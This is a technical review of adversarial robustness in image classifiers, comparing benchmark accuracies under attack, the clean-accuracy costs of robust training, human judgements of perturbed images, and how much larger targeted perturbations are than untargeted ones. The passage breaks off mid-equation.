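Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested an undefended ResNet-50 at the same budget. Its accuracy fell from 82.17% to 0.31%, an attack success rate of 99.6%. FGSM already caused errors on most images in 2014, though at different budgets. Stronger attacks bring the error rate of undefended classifiers close to 100% at the standard budget.

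### The most robust classifiers

Adversarial training has brought this rate down a long way. These RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show the progress. The last column is the attack success rate, calculated from the other two:

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
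| 2019 | With extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% | 33.6% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% | 27.7% |
| 2023 | With 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
| 2024 | With 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |

The last model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and still ranked first in April 2026. Under attack, it misclassifies 26.29% of all test images, including the 6.32% that it misclassifies without an attack.

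The second-place model, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score than the leader, at 75.28%. It adds a processing step to the features of the leading network after training. An attack that replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known figure. Other entries have had larger corrections. A network based on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added perturbations computed on a related model. The k-winners-take-all defence dropped from an already low 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

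The top models on the leaderboard are also far from typical. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models listed there have a mean robust accuracy of about 53%, and four are below 2%.

For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four adversarially trained classifiers. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches:

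| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | After AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. All the figures come from the same 1,000 images, so the 62.3% has a margin of error of about ±3 points. Wang used a shortened attack on 5,000 images and measured robust accuracies of 58.3% and 58.5% for two other leading ImageNet models. About 60% is therefore a fair summary of the best models' robust accuracy.

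CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has the same number of images but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many training examples. Without Wang's own defence, the most robust model in Wang's comparison correctly classified 73.6% of unaltered images and 42.7% after the shortened attack at 8/255. It lost 42% of its correct answers, about twice the share lost by the best CIFAR-10 model or by Swin-L on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is only half as large, however, so the similar losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not mean that the models are equally robust.

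### Newer claims

Habibi and colleagues claim higher robust accuracy for a defence that uses no adversarial training. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators, each influenced by its neighbours, and start from random states. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. They report robust accuracy at 8/255 of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100, with a clean accuracy of 86.81% on CIFAR-10. They tested the network with a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, averaging gradients over 20 random draws.

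The CIFAR-10 figure overestimates worst-case robust accuracy. When Habibi and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them to the oscillator network, its robust accuracy fell to 70.59%. This is six points lower than under AutoAttack with full access to the network, and below the accuracy of the top model on the leaderboard. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

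They argue that gradients are not masked because the black-box Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.81%, found fewer errors than the white-box attack. The ResNet-50 result suggests the opposite, since a black-box attack found more errors there than the white-box one. Accuracy under PGD was also still falling with more steps, from 76.51% at 50 steps to 76.10% at 100. The 50.44% accuracy on CIFAR-100 would be well above the 42.7% in Wang's comparison, but it too is an AutoAttack figure and may be lower under other attacks.

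The robustness of the defence depends heavily on the number of dimensions in which its oscillators rotate. With two dimensions, the network had the robustness described above. With four, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues have no theory that predicts which settings will work.

Wang's second-stage classifier reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and raised one ImageNet model from 58.3% to 60.6%. For CIFAR-10, 73.71% remains the better-supported figure until other researchers have attacked both this defence and the oscillator network.

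### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A robust model's extra errors on unaltered images are easy to overlook, because papers usually compare it only with other robust models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary classifier | Loss against the same architecture |
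|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The gap between them and the robust models reflects accuracy lost to robustness, but also differences in architecture and, in some cases, training data. The last column is better for isolating the effect of adversarial training because it covers only the models for which Bunzel found an ordinary version with exactly the same architecture (41, 9, 10 and 30 models in the four rows).

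Even this comparison makes the loss of clean accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. Many robust models learned from millions of extra images, which probably improved their clean accuracy, and the ordinary ImageNet models used older training recipes although better ones exist.

Recent robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier, compared with 12 points below for the whole group. Two RobustBench entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one. Both classify about 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%. Compared with the leading model, they are about one and a half points more accurate on unaltered images, but their robust accuracy is four to six points lower.

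A small network trained to make robustness proofs easy is at the other extreme. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its robust accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The leading models have no comparable proof, so their true robust accuracy is much less certain.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on some corrupted images as well as on clean ones. Ford and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on images with noise or blur but reduced it on images with fog or lower contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified about 55% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for the ordinary model.

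### Counted errors that people also make

All these error rates are measured against the original images' labels, so a classifier's answer can count as an error even when a person looking at the altered image would give the same answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their leading model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified each altered image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions. An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

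By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, an image that originally showed a horse might now clearly show another animal. The other invalid images showed no recognisable object.

Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Its error rate therefore drops from about 26% to about 21%, so most of the counted errors remain. This correction applies only to this model, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary networks, so the near-100% error rates of undefended classifiers probably need much less correction.

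If people correctly labeled all 7,371 altered images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. Perturbations would explain only part of the remaining error of almost 10%. On the 2,629 difficult images, people averaged about 64% accuracy after the attack, roughly 25% less than before it, so they must have misread more than a tenth of these images without any perturbation. That accounts for a third or more of their errors.

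Three raters from the research team are also too few to establish the exact share. They knew the study's purpose, and some CIFAR-10 images are so small that they are hard to recognise even without perturbation. It is more certain that some perturbations at 8/255 change what people see, contrary to the assumption behind the budget.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

The same study estimates how robust accuracy grows with more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

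loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. In the full version, E and B also depend on image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of the synthetic images match those of real images.

The formula was useful at the scales that could be tested. It suggested that the previous leading model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model.

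The formula, extrapolated much further, predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Training the leading model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

The estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so its date and cost are very uncertain. It also assumes the same kind of network and training method. A better method would change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on more efficient algorithms and architectures.

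They take the agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human accuracy of 90.46% as support for both figures. But the figures concern different images: people saw perturbations computed on the present model, while the ceiling is for attacks on a much stronger future model, whose perturbations might change the visible object more often. The agreement is suggestive but may be a coincidence.

### Errors that the benchmark does not count

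Errors can also go unnoticed when the classifier keeps its original label, for example when a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still outputs "3". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such cases among MNIST digits.

Their program started from a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, after trying small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

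At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and manual editing on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and manual editing on 88%. A person who knows what distinguishes one digit from another can therefore change most digits within a budget of 0.4, and the program's success rate is a large underestimate of how often this is possible.

One tested classifier had a proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test set was at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 of the program's altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with people's labels on only 63% of those digits and 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was correct, but the budget was so large that changes within it often altered the digit's true class.

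Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true class. If the perturbation budget is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that gives the same answer for every image within the budget must be wrong about at least one of them. Perfect robust accuracy at such a budget would therefore guarantee some errors in which the true class changes but the classifier's answer doesn't.

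Defended classifiers made more of these errors than an undefended one. Among the 21 automated examples that changed people's labels at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few examples, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several budgets and found that agreement with people declined as the budget grew.

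These budgets equal 77 and 102 levels out of 255, roughly ten times the standard CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which classifiers resisted such large changes. For natural photographs, they cite a study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Such errors are probably much rarer at 8/255, but the true class can sometimes change even at that size, as in the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

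### Robust models and human categories

A low error rate within the budget does not show that a classifier sorts images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make robust classifiers disagree. An image generator produced the images from scratch rather than by slightly altering photographs, so the results do not count toward the error rates above.

For each image, they chose two of the four ImageNet classifiers listed earlier and assigned each a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched for a generator input that made each classifier give its own target a high probability. They used all six pairs of classifiers and eight classes, and kept 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two target classes, with ten judgements for each image.

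The classifiers agreed with individual human answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50% whatever people answered, because the two classifiers in a pair always chose opposite classes, so every answer matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have found one classifier that regularly matched human answers more often than the others, but it did not.

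An individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so most of the images were not simply ambiguous.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. These models matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The images were still unusually hard for robust models, because each was chosen on the condition that two such models disagreed about it. The models would probably agree with people more often on ordinary photographs.

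## How much larger must a perturbation be to produce a chosen class?

The error rates of current classifiers count every wrong answer, so they are an upper limit on how often an attacker could force a particular class. Forcing a particular class usually takes a larger perturbation than causing an error of any kind. In published measurements, the L2 or L∞ size needed is roughly 1.2 to 3 times as large for a randomly chosen class. It can be about seven times as large for the hardest classes.

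### The nearest error is the nearest wrong class

Take an image that the classifier labels correctly as class y. For each wrong class t, let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output t, and let d be the size of the smallest one that causes any error. Then

d = min_{t ≠ y} d_t

Every perturbation that produces a wrong class t causes an error, so d cannot exceed any d_t. The smallest perturbation that causes an error produces some wrong class s, so d_s cannot exceed d. Therefore d = d_s, and no other d_t is smaller. If no perturbation produces class t, d_t is infinite.

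The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or the norm, so it holds for deep networks as well as linear ones. In a footnote to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

The identity holds for each image but not for averages over images. Suppose image A needs a perturbation of size 1 to become "lynx" and 3 to become "truck", while image B needs 3 and 1. The smallest perturbation that causes an error has size 1 for both images, but forcing either class takes an average of 2, even though neither class is harder than the other. Part of any measured gap therefore arises because an untargeted attacker can use a different class for each image.

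### What else a target class has to beat

For a linear classifier, the boundary distances that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in DeepFool are exact. Each is a logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. Suppose a photograph of a horse has logits of 10 for "horse", 8 for "deer", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "truck":

| Wrong class | Logit gap to "horse" | Length of weight difference | Distance to boundary |
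|---|---|---|---|
| deer | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| dog | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| truck | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

The nearest error is "dog" rather than the runner-up, "deer", because the gap to "dog" closes much faster. The nearest class can also change with the norm, because under L∞ the gap is divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their L2 length.

Deep networks can behave in the same way. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet photographs on which both AutoAttack and an attack targeting the wrong class with the highest logit failed. Targeting the class with the 18th-highest logit succeeded on one photograph, and targeting the class with the 52nd-highest succeeded on the other. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

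For "dog", the boundary distance of 0.3 is the full perturbation size needed. No other boundary is that close, so when the "dog" logit equals the "horse" logit, every other class's logit is still lower. For "deer" and "truck", the boundary distance is only a lower limit, because the target's logit must also exceed those of the other wrong classes.

The extra perturbation needed depends on the directions of the weight differences. Suppose the weight differences for "deer" and "dog" meet at an angle whose cosine is 0.8, and "truck" stays well behind. Moving straight to the "deer" boundary takes a perturbation of length 0.5, which also raises "dog" relative to "horse" by 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4. Since "dog" started 3 behind, it ends 1 ahead, and the classifier outputs "dog". To get "deer", the attacker must add a perpendicular change of about 0.17 to cancel that lead, for a total length of √(0.5²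 + 0.17²) ≈ 0.53.

With a cosine of 0.96, the attacker needs a perturbation of length about 0.81. If the two weight differences point in exactly the same direction, no perturbation can produce "deer", because wherever "deer" scores higher than "horse", "dog" scores higher still. A runner-up class can therefore be impossible to produce even when a small perturbation causes a different error.

### Easiest, random and hardest targets

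Carlini and Wagner measured the gap on undefended networks for the easiest, a random and the hardest wrong class. For ImageNet, they used the least likely class as the hard target. Their own attacks reached the target on every image. These are the average perturbation sizes on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, from 1,000 images per dataset, with ratios calculated from them:

| Norm | Images | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest or least likely class | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
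|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The CIFAR-10 ratios are probably too high, because the easiest class needs no change on the 20% of images that the network already misclassifies. If the averages include these images, the mean for the easiest class on the remaining images is about 0.21, and the L2 ratio for a random class drops from 1.9 to about 1.6.

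The ImageNet ratios may be too low. Carlini and Wagner label the first ImageNet column "untargeted", but they also say they approximated the easiest class by sampling 100 targets. A random sample of 100 of the 999 wrong classes has about a 10% chance of including the nearest one. If the L2 figure of 0.32 comes from such a sample, the true distance to the nearest error is probably shorter.

The ratio is largest on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as the other two datasets. This is expected from the identity, because having more wrong classes makes it more likely that one of them is very close, which helps an untargeted attacker but not one who has to reach a particular class. The networks and images also differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes.

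The gap between causing any error and forcing a chosen class is much larger when the attacker tries to change as few pixels as possible. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 48 pixels to cause an error, 410 to reach a random class and 5,200 to reach the least likely one. The last figure is more than 100 times the first, but only about 6% of the image's pixels.

They also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet photograph any desired label, but their averages do not support this in general. Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by one level out of 255, or about 0.004. On average, the perturbation had to be 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for least likely targets, or about 1.5 and 2.5 levels.

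All these sizes are upper limits on the smallest perturbation needed, so a poor search can distort the gap between causing any error and forcing a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations that DeepFool found for any error had an average L2 length of 0.85, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.51 for the hardest class. Comparing these two results would suggest that forcing a class takes a smaller perturbation than causing an error, which is impossible for the smallest perturbations.

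One-step attacks make forcing a chosen class look harder than it is. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method always caused an error at some perturbation size, but it produced a randomly chosen class on only 2% of images and never produced the least likely class. Taking many small steps raised these success rates to 99% and 98%. Reaching the least likely class still took an average L∞ change of 0.03, three times what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

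### Aiming at the least likely class

The least likely class became a common target because untargeted errors on ImageNet were often uninteresting. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) give the example of mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted errors such as a dog classified as an airplane, so they targeted the least likely class. They took repeated gradient steps of one 8-bit level, keeping the total perturbation within the allowed limit.

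Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared this attack with its untargeted counterpart on 50,000 ImageNet images. Both used the same step size and number of steps. These are the accuracies of an undefended Inception v3 network:

| L∞ budget, in levels out of 255 | Untargeted attack | Attack aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
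| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The targeted attack caused more errors than the untargeted one at every budget. The table counts all errors, whether or not the network output the target class, so this result does not mean that the least likely class is closer than the nearest error. Each error also meets the untargeted goal. At a budget of 16, errors therefore existed for at least 99.3% of the images, and the untargeted search missed them on at least 25% of all images.

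The table does not show how often the attack reached its target. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* used two iterative methods to target the least likely class, which was harder to reach than a random class, and found success rates close to 100% on undefended ImageNet networks.

The least likely class is not always the hardest to reach. In the horse example, "truck" has the lowest logit and the most distant boundary. But if its weight difference had a length of 24 instead of 8, its boundary would be 0.25 away, closer than that of "dog". Figures for the least likely class therefore approximate the worst case.

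### How image resolution changes the size of the perturbation

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in subject, number of classes and resolution all at once. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated resolution by shrinking the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30: 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food
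- ResynthDB: 17,411 synthetic images from ten image generators, where the classifier has to identify the generator

They trained 192 networks, using four architectures for each dataset and resolution and training each architecture in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, training with JPEG-compressed inputs, and training with denoised inputs. Their attack followed the gradient from the original image and stopped as soon as it reached its goal, with a budget too large to limit the attack. They summarised each network by its MSE90, the mean square error needed for 90% success.

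The next table gives the untargeted results for the most robust network in each case. The last two columns show the MSE as a typical change per pixel value, √MSE, and as a total L2 length, √(n × MSE), where n is three times the number of pixels.

| Dataset | Resolution | Most robust network | MSE90, in millionths | Typical change, in levels out of 255 | Total L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
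| VegSeed | 64 | EfficientNet, adversarial training | 667 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| VegSeed | 128 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 100 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| VegSeed | 256 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 73.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| VegSeed | 400 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 43.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 64 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 315 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Food-30 | 128 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
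| Food-30 | 256 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 86.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Food-30 | 400 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 56.6 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | MobileNet, adversarial training | 71.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ResynthDB | 128 | MobileNet, adversarial training | 37.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ResynthDB | 256 | EfficientNet, adversarial training | 6.48 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| ResynthDB | 400 | CLIP features, JPEG compression | 3.28 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

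Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution rises. This is clearly true when perturbations are measured by MSE. On Food-30, the MSE90 fell at every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of architecture and training. But the total L2 length of the perturbation for the most robust Food-30 network rose from 2.0 to 5.2. An attacker with a fixed limit on L2 length would find larger images harder to attack, while one who can change every pixel value by a small amount would find them easier.

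Neither MSE nor L2 length gives a neutral comparison across image sizes. Suppose someone doubles an image's resolution by repeating each pixel in a two-by-two block, and the classifier averages each block. The attacker can repeat the perturbation in the same way, which leaves the MSE unchanged and doubles the L2 length. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side would then multiply the L2 length by 6.25. On Food-30 it rose only about 2.6 times, so large images are easier to attack than they would be under duplication alone, even though the perturbation is longer.

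Food-30 is also the only dataset for which the table follows a single architecture. On VegSeed, the MSE90 falls about 15-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, but part of that drop comes from switching from EfficientNet to ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 alone, the MSE90 falls from 242 to 43.2 millionths, a 5.6-fold drop that is almost the same as on Food-30. The L2 length of the perturbation for ResNet-50 rises at every step, from 1.7 to 4.6.

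On ResynthDB, the most robust architecture changes twice. The last one uses image features from CLIP, a pretrained network, and resizes every image to 224 by 224 before classifying it, so its result at 400 pixels doesn't test a network that takes larger inputs. The typical perturbation is also less than half an 8-bit level, so rounding the altered image to whole levels could undo some of the perturbations.

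### Does the gap narrow at higher resolution?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then aimed the same attack at every wrong class, using only the most robust networks. The next table divides the targeted MSE90 by the untargeted one. In brackets are the square roots, which compare the L2 lengths:

| Dataset | Target class | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
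| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, on average, reaching a chosen class took a perturbation 1.5 to 2.0 times as large as the one needed to cause any error. For the hardest class, the ratio was 1.7 to 2.5. They chose the hardest class once for the whole test set, and choosing it for each image would probably give higher ratios. They also checked every pair of true and target classes and found none for which the attack was practically impossible.

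Because both attacks use images of the same size, the ratio of total lengths is the square root of the ratio of MSEs. The ratios are therefore easier to interpret than the trend in MSE itself.

The evidence that the gap narrows is weaker. The average ratio falls steadily on Food-30, where the architecture stays the same, but measured by length it falls only from 1.89 to 1.62. VegSeed shows a larger drop, most of it between 128 and 256 pixels, where the architecture also stays the same. On ResynthDB the ratio falls and then rises to above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute such exceptions to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations, but the change to the CLIP-based network at 400 pixels is at least as plausible an explanation.

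They also state that the absolute difference between the two MSE values decreases consistently on all the datasets. The one exception is the hardest ResynthDB class, where the difference rises slightly between 256 and 400 pixels, from 17.6 to 18.0 millionths. A falling difference is weak evidence anyway, since it would occur whenever both values shrink by the same factor.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tuned the step size for the untargeted attack to keep the perturbations small, but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted attack. Poorly chosen steps tend to give larger perturbations, so the measured ratios may be too high. If the fixed step suited some resolutions better than others, it could also have created or hidden part of the trend. Repeating the experiment with equally tuned attacks and the same architecture at every resolution would settle both questions.

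### A theorem about large images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem in which the ratio approaches 1 as images get larger. It starts from a fact about the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, which contains every possible image with n pixel values. If a region fills at least half of this cube, the points farther than ε from it fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube. This is about 4% at ε = 1 and less than 0.001% at ε = 2, however large n is. These distances are tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is √n long, or about 693 for a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels.

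An untargeted attacker can use this fact directly. If the true class's region fills less than half the cube, the regions of all the wrong classes together fill more than half. The region of a single target class may be much smaller, so the proof for a chosen class needs an extra step:

1. Let V be the share of the cube on which the classifier outputs the target class, and let ε₀ = √(ln(1/V)/π). Expand that region by slightly more than ε₀ in every direction. It now fills at least half the cube.
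2. Expand it by a further ε. The points still outside fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube.
3. Suppose that images of the true class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniformly distributed points. Then at most a share U × e^(−πε²) of them are too far from the target region to reach it.

Step 1 follows by contradiction. If the expanded region filled less than half the cube, the remainder would fill more than half. By the starting fact, the points more than ε₀ from the remainder would then fill less than V. But the original target region fills V, and all of it lies more than ε₀ from the remainder.

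Choosing the class therefore adds about ε₀ to the perturbation's length. If every class fills an equal share, ε₀ is 0.93 for 15 classes and 1.48 for 1,000. For a fixed MSE, the untargeted length ε grows with √n, so ε₀ becomes negligible as n increases. The ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE is at most about (1 + ε₀/ε)², although the published theorem gives the looser limit (1 + 2ε₀/ε)².

In the experiments, however, the MSE fell as n grew, so ε grew more slowly than √n and hardly grew at all on ResynthDB. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the ratio to fall steadily on that dataset.

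One can compare the published limit with the measured ratios by using the untargeted L2 lengths above for ε and assuming that all classes fill equal shares of the cube:

| Dataset | | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | limit | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| VegSeed | measured | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | limit | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Food-30 | measured | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
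| ResynthDB | limit | 8.0 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| ResynthDB | measured | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

The measured ratio exceeds the limit in five of the twelve cases, once only narrowly. With the tighter limit, it does so in nine.

This does not refute the theorem, because the equal shares are an assumption. Most points in the cube look like random static, and a network need not divide them evenly among kinds of vegetable seed. For VegSeed at 64 pixels, the published limit would rise to the measured 3.82 if the smallest region filled 0.3% of the cube. The attack may also have missed shorter targeted perturbations. But the limit cannot explain the observed ratios, because it depends so heavily on the unmeasured volume of the smallest region.

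The density U in step 3 is a more serious problem, because the theorem gives a useful limit only if the images of a class are spread fairly evenly through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the opposite. They estimated the volume of a box containing all of a class's images, aligned with the main directions in which those images vary, and wrote it as e^(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Each class therefore occupies an extremely small part of the cube, and that part shrinks rapidly as resolution rises.

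At 64 by 64 pixels, the average λ was 1.82 and n is 12,288, so U would have to be at least about e^22,000. At the measured untargeted length, the factor e^(−πε²) is only about e^(−26), so the upper limit on the share of images out of reach is far above 100% and therefore uninformative. The limit would become useful only if the MSE exceeded λ/π, or about 0.58, which means changing a typical pixel value by three quarters of its full range.

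The estimates of λ are rough. To get enough images for the calculation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 altered copies per class with flips, rotations, crops and similar changes, starting from only 300 photographs for VegSeed. These copies may not reflect how much a class really varies. Still, the theorem would apply at the measured distortions only if the estimates of λ were more than 800 times too large.

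They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for real images. They do not determine whether the effect of resolution comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the distribution of real images or the network architecture.

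## Does aiming at each wrong class in turn find more errors?

Forcing a chosen class usually takes a larger perturbation than causing any error, but a search that aims at each wrong class in turn often finds errors that an untargeted search misses. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the difference in measured robust accuracy between the two searches ranges from about half a percentage point to almost five. Aiming at each class can find more errors because the nearest error always belongs to some wrong class. A search aimed at that class needs no larger a perturbation than an untargeted search, and it is less likely to start in the wrong direction.

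### How an untargeted search misses an error

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the problem with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single number as its input. Suppose, in a case like theirs, that the true class is "cat", that the attacker can add any δ between −1 and 1 to the input, and that the gaps between the logits are

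- z_lynx − z_cat = −0.6 + 0.5δ
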